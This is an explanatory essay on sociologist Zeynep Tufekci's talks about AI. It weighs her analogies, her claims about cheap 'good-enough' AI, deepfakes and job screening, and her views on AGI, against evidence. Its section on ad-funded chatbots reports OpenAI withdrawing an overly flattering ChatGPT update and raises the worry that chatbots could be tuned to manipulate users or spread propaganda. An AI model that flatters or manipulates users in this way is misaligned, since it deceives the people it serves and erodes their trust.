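# Zeynep Tufekci's interviews, podcasts and talks on artificial intelligence

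## Her appearances on AI and the historical comparisons she uses in them

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist who teaches at Princeton University and writes a column for the New York Times. She began as a programmer and, as a student in Turkey, worked for IBM, whose internal network let her put technical questions to colleagues around the world. In a 2026 lecture covered by the student outlet Elon News Network, she recalled that someone in Japan would answer without knowing that she was "a teenager or a young woman". The experience drew her from programming into sociology. She studied protest movements that organised online, wrote the book *Twitter and Tear Gas* about them, and later reached a wide readership with her columns on Covid. She has spoken often about artificial intelligence since 2023, and her thesis has changed little in that time. She argues that AI changes society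 by being cheap, widespread and good enough, whether or not it ever surpasses people.

Four terms recur in these talks. *Generative AI* is AI that produces text, images, sound or video. A *large language model* (LLM), the basis of chatbots, is a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks, while *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. Tufekci does not always distinguish the last two. The abstract of her 2025 MIT lecture, on MIT's event page *2024-25 Morison Prize and Lecture with Zeynep Tufekci* (2025), describes AGI as the point at which machine intelligence "matches or exceeds" that of humans, and the next sentence calls the machines "newly-superintelligent".

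### What survives of each appearance

- December 2023: the podcast GZERO World released an interview that its host, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, had recorded with her outdoors at the Paris Peace Forum in November. GZERO Media's *Talking AI* is a full transcript, short and entirely about AI. The episode page, GZERO Media (2023), carries the date 23 December.
- 12 January 2024: she lectured at the University of Amsterdam, which had just given her an honorary doctorate. Only an announcement and abstract survive, in AlgoSoc's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the thesis is already there. Facial recognition matters, on this account, because machines can do it "well enough, cheaply and at scale of billions".
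- Early 2024: Joshua Brown, a science writer at the University of Vermont, interviewed her ahead of a lecture there on 6 March. The full text survives.
- February 2025: she appeared on International Horizons, a podcast of the City University of New York. Ralph Bunche Institute's *The Internet, Power, and the Deep State* is a "slightly edited" transcript with some obvious slips (presidents "enact terrorists", where she must have said tariffs). Most of it concerns American politics, Turkey and pandemics. The host mentions the German election due that Sunday, so they spoke a few days before 23 February.
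- 24 February 2025: she gave the Morison Lecture at MIT. The fullest account is a student newspaper report, The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), which mixes quotation with paraphrase.
- 2 December 2025: she addressed the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in Chicago. Two reports quote her at some length: Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, for the society's own bulletin, and Health Data Management's *A tech observer says we’re thinking about AI in the wrong way*.
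- 3 December 2025, probably: she gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in San Diego. Her abstract is public, on NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, and a listener published detailed notes (Yin, in *Invited talk*). The video is open only to people who attended, according to Ingram, in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*.
- 12 March 2026: she gave the Baird Lecture at Elon University in North Carolina. Besides the student report there is the university's own, Elon University's *Zeynep Tufekci encourages Elon students to ask ‘tough questions’ about artificial intelligence* (2026).
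- 4 June 2026: she delivered the Fulbright Distinguished Lecture at King's College London, then joined a panel with the computer scientist Elena Simperl and the former technology secretary Michelle Donelan. Both hosts published summaries: Fulbright Commission's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) and King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026). The full recording is on YouTube.

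Sources disagree on the date of Tufekci's NeurIPS keynote. Princeton's AI and Society Lab's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) gives the date as 2 December and the audience as nearly 10,000 people. The conference's advance programme, NeurIPS (2025), lists the talk for 2:30pm on 3 December. The later date is more likely because she was on stage in Chicago on the 2nd.

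Reports can also misstate what she says about her life. According to the Elon News Network account, IBM's network gave the young Tufekci "early access to AI", but her quotations around that phrase are all about exchanging messages with other programmers.

Her comparisons about the car and the printing press do not appear in any of the three full texts. They come from her abstracts, sentences reporters quoted, and one listener's notes. Only the third comparison, about Facebook, is in a transcript.

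### The car as a faster horse

Early motorists called their machines horseless carriages, and people asked how fast they went, as they would have asked about a horse. The most careful written version of this comparison is in *Executive Summary for AI and Society Lab at Princeton*, which describes how the effects of cars change as their number grows. Replacing a few thousand horses with cars leaves less manure on city streets, as the car's early defenders promised. Ten thousand cars get their few owners around faster. Ten million cars cause traffic jams, and mass ownership lets people leave the city for the suburbs, which leads to long commutes and isolation. Hundreds of millions of cars lead to resource wars and climate change.

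The growing number of cars can change a system even if each car hardly changes, and a race between one car and one horse could not have shown that suburbs would result. She compares such a race to tests that pit one AI system against one person. At RSNA she said more briefly that if you swap 100,000 horses for 100,000 cars, "you change the way a system functions", as Klenske quotes her.

At MIT, according to The Tech, she also said that "Cars beat horses not because they were faster" but because people could get hold of them so much more easily. That became true only with the Model T of 1908 and the assembly line that followed. For its first two decades, the car was a rich person's toy. The history still supports her point, since the fall in price remade the landscape. But the car also had to become reliable enough to be worth buying even at a low price, and people found that out by testing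 cars, so dull performance measurements show when a technology is about to spread widely enough to have the effects she describes.

### Facebook and the Obama campaign

The third comparison is a story about herself. She told International Horizons that headlines in 2012 credited Facebook with helping Barack Obama win and hailed it as good for democracy. She was then an obscure sociology professor, and she pitched the New York Times an opinion piece "on a lark". It was her first for the paper and, by her account, very mild. She argued that candidates will use whatever tools they have, but that nobody outside Facebook could see what it was doing, which advertisements it carried or whom they targeted. She said the public should have some insight into this, whoever benefited, and called on the White House to pass laws.

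The reaction astonished her. She says senior people at Facebook and in the White House were "very, very angry" and told her that this was a great tool for their side and always would be. They reasoned that data scientists would never work for Republicans, because data scientists believe in climate science and Republicans do not. She thought they were "delusional" about how power and technology work. After Donald Trump won in 2016, one of them phoned to apologise and said she had been right. She replied that it was not just her, since a large body of scholarship supported the same view.

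Of the three comparisons, this is the only one in which she published her warning beforehand rather than choosing the case afterwards. The article is public, but the angry conversations and the apology rest on her memory more than eight years later. She declined to name the caller, though she said that he had spoken about it publicly. The story also varies between tellings, so the transcript is the version to use. Only days after the podcast, she told the MIT audience just that "people thought I was exaggerating". The Fulbright Commission summary of the London lecture replaces the single caller with "critics" who conceded that she was entirely correct.

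The episode supports a fairly narrow claim, that people who hold a new tool tend to assume they will keep it. According to Yin, Tufekci concluded at NeurIPS that such tools help whoever uses them most effectively. At MIT she applied the same point to governments that hope to lock LLMs away, calling it naive to think that a technology will be "your tool and your tool alone".

### The printing press and the Church

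The printing press comparison carries the most weight in her talks because people died in the conflicts that followed. In the fifteenth century the Catholic Church sold indulgences, certificates that remitted punishment for sins, which clerks wrote out by hand. When printing arrived, she told the radiologists, the Church was "super-excited" (Health Data Management). It expected more indulgences, more Latin Bibles and a stronger faith. Instead, Martin Luther and other reformers printed pamphlets against the sale of indulgences and put the Bible into languages that ordinary people read, and the Church broke apart. According to Yin's notes, people at the time also judged printed books by the imagery of manuscripts, when the text was what mattered.

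Her account of the Church's hopes is broadly right. Indulgences printed in Mainz in 1454 and 1455 are among the earliest dated pieces of European printing. But some churchmen foresaw trouble. The archbishop of Mainz, who was particularly worried about translations into German, set up a censorship commission in the 1480s. In 1487, thirty years before Luther's theses, Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to seek approval before publishing. The Church had more trouble containing the danger than imagining it, which is a different lesson from the one she draws.

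*Printing and Protestants* (2014), by the economist Jared Rubin, is the best-known statistical test of whether printing caused the Reformation. A rich or literate town might both attract a printer and welcome Luther, so comparing cities directly would mislead. Rubin instead used distance from Mainz, where European printing began. Printers spread outwards from there, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press for reasons that had little to do with their religious leanings. By this method, a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The effect is large, but the estimate assumes that distance from Mainz had no effect on religion except through printing, and one can doubt that. A press was also not enough by itself, since Venice was one of Europe's great printing centres and stayed Catholic.

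In the NeurIPS abstract, Tufekci writes that the religious wars which followed printing caused "proportionally more deaths than all other major wars and pandemics since combined". She gives no region or source for this claim. The worst of these wars was the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, fought mainly in the German lands, where hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did. Historians disagree about how far the Holy Roman Empire's population fell. Geoffrey Parker put the fall at about 15 to 20 per cent, while Günther Franz, writing in 1940, put it at a third or more.

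The claim is false for the world. Common estimates for the Thirty Years' War run from about 5 to 8 million dead, and the French wars of religion add perhaps 2 to 4 million, for a total of around 2 per cent of the some 550 million people then alive. The Second World War alone killed about 3 per cent of humanity, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza add to that. The totals are closer for Europe, but the claim is still false. The religious wars killed perhaps a tenth of Europe's population, and the two world wars together killed about the same share, not counting the Napoleonic Wars and the epidemics.

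Her claim could be true only of Germany. The two world wars killed roughly 12 to 14 per cent of Germans, taking each war's dead as a share of the population at the time. The claim holds comfortably if Franz's estimate of a third is right. If Parker's estimate of 15 per cent is right, the tolls are nearly equal, and counting the wars and epidemics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries could make the claim false.

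She may have said something more careful in the keynote itself. Yin's notes on it record only that about a third of the German population died, which is at the high end of the estimates but defensible. But the abstract is the version anyone can look up, and it needs the words "in Germany" to be plausible.

The causal chain is also long. The Thirty Years' War began more than 160 years after the first printed indulgences, and by its later stages Catholic France was fighting alongside Protestant Sweden for reasons of state. Printing helped create the division that the war grew out of, but the abstract calls the deaths a result of printing, which leaves out the decisions of several generations of princes.

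### What the comparisons can show about AI

The printing press and the car both upset society without outthinking anyone, so either is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot upset society until it outthinks people. Both made something people already wanted cheap and plentiful, and institutions that had relied on its scarcity gave way. The corrections above don't affect this use of the comparisons, which doesn't depend on a death toll.

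Tufekci's historical examples cannot show how likely such an upheaval is. She picked them because they turned out to be momentous and surprising, and she offers no count of the technologies that arrived with similar fanfare and changed little, or that did roughly what people expected. She would need such a count to support her claim, quoted by the Fulbright Commission, that "we systematically miss the looming impact" of major technologies. That claim would also apply to her own forecasts, and Klenske reports that she included herself among the people with a poor record of prediction. The year before, she had told Brown that predictions are "not really what I do" and that she aimed to analyse trade-offs.

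The comparisons also don't settle which features of AI matter. A printing press copies what a person has written, whereas an LLM does the writing. Nobody buying a car needed it to be a horse, but many employers buying AI want it to do what an employee does, so comparing it with people matters to them. In the Vermont interview, Tufekci herself gave the best reason not to rely much on analogy. AI is "a very specific set of technologies", she said, with its own weaknesses, costs and trade-offs, "and that's what we should talk about". By that standard, her case has to rest on what easily produced text, images and voices do to particular institutions, such as schools that set essays or employers who read cover letters.

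## How cheap, good-enough AI does harm in her account

Tufekci called her MIT lecture "What if the Real Threat is Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence?" The Tech paraphrased her as meaning AI that may not be as smart as a person but is cheap and widely available. She had already told Bremmer in 2023 that a system doesn't need to pass the bar exam before a government uses it to decide who gets benefits. In her account, such AI does harm by letting companies and governments cheaply work out things about people that once took an expensive investigation, and by letting anyone cheaply imitate the letters, voices and pictures that people had treated as evidence.

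### Cheap inference about job applicants

Her main example of the first danger, in the GZERO Media transcript, is a company that uses AI to choose among job applicants. The company knows that human recruiters favour people like themselves, so it checks the system for racial and gender bias and corrects what it finds. Its new hires are diverse and everything looks fine. But it also asked the system to match its existing high performers, and the system has been rejecting everyone prone to chronic depression, which nobody at the company asked for or knows about.

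The company could correct the bias it knew about because it could count its hires by race and gender, but it can't do the same for applicants prone to depression. American law bars most employers from asking about disabilities before they offer a job, which protects applicants but also makes this kind of discrimination hard to notice. The law also forbids hiring criteria that screen out disabled people without a business reason, even unintentionally, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that the criteria had done so.

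Employers might also do this on purpose, to avoid likely union organisers and whistle-blowers. In the past, an employer would have had to spend "like $10,000 investigating each person", so few bothered. If AI can do it "80% of the time and it just costs 10 cents", she says, they will use it.

To see what her figures imply, suppose that 10,000 people apply for jobs and 500 of them are likely to organise a union. Investigating everyone would cost $100 million, while the AI would cost $1,000. If the AI is right about 80 per cent of the likely organisers and 80 per cent of everyone else, it correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 1,900. More than four in five of the people it rejects are therefore rejected by mistake, and they will never learn why they were turned down. The employer may not care, because it still has 7,700 applicants to choose from and only 100 of them are likely organisers.

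So 80 per cent could well be good enough for the employer, but it is unclear whether AI can reach it. Tufekci says scientific studies show that AI can infer depression from people's Instagram posts, that people shown the same posts can't, and that the signs are subtler than grey colours. She names no study, but the best known is *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017). It used 43,950 photos from 166 users, 71 of whom had a history of depression, to train software on features such as colour, the number of faces and the number of comments. In a typical 100 observations, each covering one person's posts on one day, the software caught 37 from depressed users, missed 17, raised 23 false alarms and correctly cleared the other 23. It therefore found about 70 per cent of the depressed cases but also flagged half of the healthy ones.

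| 10,000 applicants, 500 with the trait | Right about 80% of both groups | Reece and Danforth's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,900 | 4,750 |
| Share of flagged people who have the trait | 17% | 7% |
| Share of remaining applicants who have the trait | 1.3% | 3.1% |

At those rates the employer rejects half its applicants for a modest result. When Reece and Danforth used only photos from before the users' diagnosis, which is closer to her example, the software found about a third of the depressed cases, with fewer false alarms. Combining many days of posts or using a newer model might work better. Her description of the evidence also needs correcting. Depressed users did post bluer, darker and greyer photos, but ordinary people's ratings of how sad a photo looked also predicted depression, though less well than the software's measurements. She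 is right that the software picked up signs that people missed, since its clues barely overlapped with theirs.

For her claim about union organisers and whistle-blowers, she cites only "the literature". Employers certainly have a motive. Business Insider reported in 2020 that the grocery chain Whole Foods scored its stores by their risk of unionising. But scoring a store is much easier than scoring an unknown job applicant.

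### Load-bearing friction and the five proofs

The second danger comes from imitation. Some difficulties are useful in ways nobody planned. Applying for a job takes time, for example, which discourages people who aren't serious and so filters applicants for the employer. At NeurIPS, according to Yin, Tufekci called this *load-bearing friction*. At MIT she compared society to a game of Jenga, in which moving one piece can bring down others. Printing and the car removed difficulties too, but generative AI removes the difficulty of producing language, voices and pictures, which people rely on to judge one another.

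Yin's notes list five kinds of proof that she thinks AI is destroying:

- Proof of effort. A customised cover letter used to show that the applicant had spent time on it. Software can now write thousands.
- Proof of authenticity. A familiar voice on the phone used to mean a familiar person. She asked the Elon students to imagine a scammer who uses AI to search Instagram for students on holiday in Cancun, finds the phone numbers and leaves voicemails asking for "$800 a pop", as Elon University quotes her.
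- Proof of accuracy. A well-written paper with plenty of citations used to suggest an author who knew the subject. An LLM gives sound papers and nonsense the same professional finish.
- Proof of sincerity. Chatbots say "I" and try to please, so they give every sign of meaning what they say, with nobody there to mean it.
- Proof of humanity. Art matters to people partly because another vulnerable person made it. She also expects artists to stop sharing their work publicly if they lose their moral and financial rights in it.

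The NeurIPS abstract adds a sixth, "veracity", which she seems to have included under accuracy in the talk. More depends on some of these proofs than on others. Banks and courts need to know whether a voice or a document is genuine. Someone who learns that a machine made a song has also lost something, but no institution stops working as a result.

The holiday scam combines both dangers, since the scammer uses AI to find the victims and to fool them. It also needs very little accuracy. If each call costs 10 cents, a thousand calls cost $100, and the scammer profits even if only one parent pays $800.

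### What happened to cover letters

According to Yin, Tufekci expects that gatekeepers who can no longer trust applications will go back to hiring through their networks and from Ivy League universities. This would hurt capable people without connections, who used cover letters to get noticed.

Economists have a theory of why the letters worked. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that effort can signal ability if able people find it easier to make, because then only they find it worth making. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between 2021 and 2024. They used an LLM to score how closely proposals were tailored to the job.

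Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a freelancer as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the work. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. Her account predicts this, but the friction lost was surprisingly small, since the median freelancer before ChatGPT spent only 42 seconds between opening a job post and applying.

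Galdin and Silbert also estimated that if proposals carried no information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures come from a simulation built on data from before ChatGPT, so they do not describe who actually got hired afterwards. Even in the simulation, the total loss to employers and workers is only about 1 per cent, because employers pay less for the weaker workers they hire. In the real data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, yet the rate at which employers hired someone fell by only 3 per cent and the completion rate by 1 per cent. LLMs also make coding easier, which may have hidden some of the damage. Able freelancers seem to have lost the most, but the market continued to function.

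Other studies find fairly small effects. Columbia Business School summarises experiments in which generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs put more value on good letters written by people.

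In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers who lose the signal choose more by price. None of this evidence shows employers turning to networks or prestige. They would have trouble doing so on Freelancer.com, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability there.

Employers could also build a better filter, such as a short trial task or more interviews. But the old filter took up applicants' time, while employers would have to pay for a new one, and nobody will interview 63 people for a $100 job. AI can do the interviews cheaply, though. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned some 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer or an AI one. The AI's interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, and more of the people hired were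 still there a month later. At MIT, Tufekci described automated screening only as the other side of an arms race, but this experiment suggests it can sometimes replace the filter that AI broke.

### From the school essay to in-class writing

She was more hopeful about replacing filters when she first wrote about ChatGPT. In a December 2022 column, which Jordan News reprinted as *What would Plato say about ChatGPT?*, she proposed that schools "flip" the classroom. Students would watch lectures and do research at home, then write their essays in class under supervision. They could use ChatGPT as a tool along the way. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2022) quoted, she argued that Plato was wrong to fear writing and that it would be just as wrong to resist a technology that makes information easier to gather. She wanted policies to support people whose skills the technology replaced.

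Three years later she included the school essay in her list of destroyed proofs. The two positions are compatible, since an essay written in class can still prove something even if one written at home no longer does. But in 2022 she treated the lost proof as a problem that a teacher could solve by having students do research at home and write in class, and by 2025 she saw it as part of a general breakdown. The 2022 solution also has a gap, because students can hand their research to a chatbot as easily as their essays. Hess, in *Will ChatGPT Unflip the Classroom?*, expects that schools will have to move more of the work back to where teachers can watch it, which would restore the proof but take up class time.

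### How arXiv responded to a flood of papers

The clearest institutional test so far comes from arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. That limit is a very good example of Tufekci's load-bearing friction, because moderators relied on it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then doubled again in two years, to 40,363, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets in a month.

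On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a measure Boboris calls a "stopgap". The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out that large groups can take turns submitting, since the limit applies only to the person who submits.

The cap followed several other filters, some of which look much like the retreat to networks and prestige that she predicted. In late 2025 arXiv began to require outside peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, The Decoder reported. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026).

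But arXiv also adopted a rule that covers the content of the paper itself. Authors risk a year's suspension if a submission contains clear evidence that they didn't check an LLM's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions the model left in the text, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) liked the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Software can at least look for fake references. One analysis described by The Next Web found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold increase but still under half a per cent of papers. Checking for fake references also misses the papers Tufekci worries about most, which cite real work but are still wrong.

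The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap recreates the old limit by policy and ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare. She would prefer a new system suited to researchers who now get from question to result in days. She disputes the repair but not Tufekci's account of what broke. For now, arXiv has mostly put friction back, which is quicker than inventing a filter that separates good papers from bad ones.

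### Fake video and the demand for surveillance

According to Yin's notes on her NeurIPS talk, Tufekci predicts that people who can't tell what is real will demand government cameras everywhere, and even chips, because societies in turmoil tend to ask for order. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, told WBUR (2025) that in his experiments people can no longer reliably tell fake still images or voices from real ones, and that video is close behind.

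She had made a similar argument in an August 2025 column, after the television host Chris Cuomo shared a fake video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In the column, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted as *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional* (2025), she called video one of the last forms of evidence that was hard to fake. Without it, she argued, people have to find a reputable source, and they no longer agree on which sources are reputable. *Deepfake—And Our Resulting Loss of Attention and Credibility* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes her warning that unless someone develops other ways to verify recordings, "governments will step right into the void".

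The column's argument depends only on an opportunistic government. The talk's argument also depends on a public that wants to be watched, and she offers no evidence of one. Her earlier column, *A.I. isn’t sole problem; it’s the disbelief it creates* (Tufekci, 2024), gives a reason to doubt that such a public exists. It discussed Donald Trump's false accusation that Kamala Harris's campaign had faked a photo of a crowd. She wrote that fake images give politicians an excuse to lie to supporters who are "already eager to believe the lie". People who are content with a convenient falsehood have little reason to ask for more cameras.

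People can also check a recording in other ways. Her August 2025 column mentions a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread in May 2023. The local fire department denied within minutes that there had been an explosion, and share prices recovered. She puts the temporary loss at $500 billion, but the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent, which is closer to $100 billion. American courts have long required whoever offers a video as evidence to show that it is what they say it is. In Minneapolis in early 2026, bystanders' videos of federal agents still carried weight with the public, partly because several people had filmed the same events. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society replied to her column that lawyers and engineers had been working on the authenticity problem for years.

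These checks work best for public events. A parent who gets a call in a child's voice can't confirm it with a public source such as a fire department, though hanging up and calling the child back would stop many of these scams. Her move from these problems to mass surveillance is the least supported part of her account.

### Chatbots paid for by advertising

Tufekci extended her warning about sincerity to how AI companies will make money. According to Yin's notes on her NeurIPS talk, she argued that coding tools alone won't earn enough to justify the companies' valuations, so they will turn to advertising, sales commissions and product placement. They will then want chatbots that keep people talking and win their trust. People will also ask these chatbots about immigration and politics, which would make the chatbots a means of propaganda. She expected the result to be, in the words of the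 notes, "exponentially worse" than social media's effect on polarisation.

She was right that the advertisements were coming. Later that month Meta started using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads to show them. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It labelled the ads, placed them below the answers and matched them to the conversation. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Anthropic said the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads.

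An ad below an answer is much less worrying than an answer written to sell something, and OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT won't give such answers. But people outside the company can't easily check whether it keeps that promise, and Tufekci made the same complaint about Facebook in 2012. A chatbot can also become manipulative without any advertising. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT far too flattering, and blamed the problem partly on giving too much weight to users' immediate approval.

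Researchers disagree about how much social media polarised people, which weakens the comparison with it. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in polarisation. Chatbots may be more persuasive than feeds, though. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an LLM reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theories, but an advertiser or a government could give one different instructions.

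## What she says about superintelligence, timelines and jobs

None of the harms Tufekci describes requires AI that is smarter than people, and she has never given a date for when such AI might arrive. When Brown asked her in 2024 what the next big things were, she declined to predict any, because what happens depends on what people choose to do. A year later she told her MIT audience "I don't have crystal balls", according to The Tech. In her NeurIPS abstract, she warns of chaos "long before, or if ever, AGI is reached", so she doesn't assume that AGI will come.

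Tufekci has come closest to giving a timeline in a 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, where she called a Terminator-style robot uprising "a distant threat". That was five years before ChatGPT, so she can't have originally based this view on how LLMs work.

### Three claims about AGI

Tufekci makes three claims on the subject but argues for only one of them. She says that AGI is the wrong benchmark, that existential risk is a separate question, and that a Terminator is much less likely than the misuse of cheap AI.

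Tufekci gives good reasons for thinking AGI is the wrong benchmark. She told Bremmer in the GZERO Media interview that calculators and animals already beat people at many things, and that this isn't "the key pivot around which society changes". She puts more weight on how cheap the technology is and the scale at which it can be used. The abstract of her February 2025 Princeton University seminar, *Risks and Turbulence from Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence*, adds that the new technology may not outperform the old. These points show that upheaval could come before AGI, but not that AGI would matter little if it came. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if the AI companies succeed.

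When Bremmer raised existential risk, she set the subject aside, replying that whether smarter AI brings such a risk is "the other question". Her lab, Princeton's AI and Society Lab, is less neutral in its summary. It acknowledges that many risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", then contrasts the urgent problem of ad-funded chatbots with "far-fetched future scenarios".

She told Bremmer that the powerful using cheaper AI was "much more likely to happen compared to Arnold Schwarzenegger" arriving from the future. Klenske quotes her as saying at RSNA that her nightmare was "less Terminator and more Big Brother", though in the TED talk she had said that Orwell's *1984* was the wrong dystopia for this century. She offers no argument for the comparison with the Terminator. It is probably right, and few people who fear extinction would dispute it, since companies and governments already misuse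 AI. But it doesn't settle which danger deserves more attention, because a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Her usual talk title, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", also suggests that one fear distracts from another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about it, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments can't rule out that legislators, whose time is limited, trade one concern off against the other.

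### Why she calls LLMs plausibility engines

Her technical argument starts from two ways of building AI. In a *symbolic* system, programmers write rules and the machine applies them. In a *connectionist* system, a network of simple units adjusts the strength of its connections until it reproduces the patterns in many examples. According to a table in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, knowledge is explicit in a symbolic system and "dispersed over connection weights" in a connectionist one. An engineer can find the rule that caused a symbolic system's mistake, but can't do the same for an LLM, which is connectionist and has no such rules.

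LLMs are connectionist systems that turn the text so far into long lists of numbers and use these to compute a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Tufekci therefore calls an LLM a *plausibility engine*. Health Data Management quotes her telling the radiologists that LLMs "don't have true or false built into their operating systems". They produce likely text, which is often also true.

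She adds that nearly everyone who imagined AI in earlier fiction or philosophy imagined the symbolic kind, so people now fear or hope for the wrong kind of machine. The Terminator doesn't fit this claim well, because in the 1991 sequel it says that its processor is a neural net. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who warn most loudly of catastrophe, helped invent modern connectionist AI.

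### The cipher example

At NeurIPS she illustrated the difference between LLMs and people with an example that Yin wrote down as "Cipher 2 vs Cipher 13". *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Princeton, her own university, is almost certainly the source, since it compares the same two ciphers.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv". Anyone who can undo a shift of 2 can undo a shift of 13 by counting further. But people on web forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and McCoy and colleagues estimated that it was about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. For each possible shift, they gave 100 encoded sentences to GPT-4, told it the shift and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded about half the sentences correctly at a shift of 13, and 2 per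 cent at a shift of 2. It turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. The best answer is the one that maximises

P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

where the second factor is how likely the sentence is in general. With a cipher that factor shouldn't matter, because only one sentence fits the code and the first factor is zero for all others. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to several candidates, however, and then the more ordinary sentence tends to win. The results fit this explanation. At a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51 per cent when the right answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable jumble of words.

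This is good evidence for her description of LLMs as they were in 2023. By the time she used the example, it was two years old and OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 and found that the weakness was smaller but still there. GPT-4 had scored only 3 per cent at forming a word from the second letter of each word in a list, and o1 scored 99.9 per cent. With ordinary sentences, o1 did about as well on a rare cipher as on a common one. But its accuracy on ciphers fell from 92 to 47 per cent as the right answer became less probable.

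Current models can also get around the problem by writing and running a short program that undoes any shift. That would not surprise Tufekci, who thinks LLMs need outside tools, but it makes the cipher a poor test of what people can now do with LLMs.

### From radiologists to most jobs

Health Data Management reported that she said at RSNA that AI would not replace radiologists but would become a necessary adjunct to them. Events so far support her. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, but hospitals were still hiring them when she spoke.

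In London six months later, she applied the point to the whole economy. King's College London reports her view that fears of mass unemployment are "largely misplaced", because AI has struggled even with customer service. She called AI "a useful toaster" there, and the Fulbright Commission explains that AI handles predictable, "deterministic" tasks well and does poorly on the rest. "Deterministic" is the wrong word, because decoding a cipher is fully deterministic and GPT-4 failed at it.

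Her New York Times column of 30 June 2026 better distinguishes the work LLMs can do reliably from the work they can't. *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I.* (Simanaitis, 2026) gives its headline as "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact". In the abridged reprint, *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (Oman Observer, 2026), she argues that LLMs can judge only what is probable and can't test whether an answer is correct, "and they'll never be able to on their own". In most jobs, she says, they will therefore go badly wrong now and then, and no upgrade will change that. She exempts *verifiable domains*, such as coding, where an automated process can check whether the output is right. Surgery, customer service and teaching fourth grade can't be checked this way.

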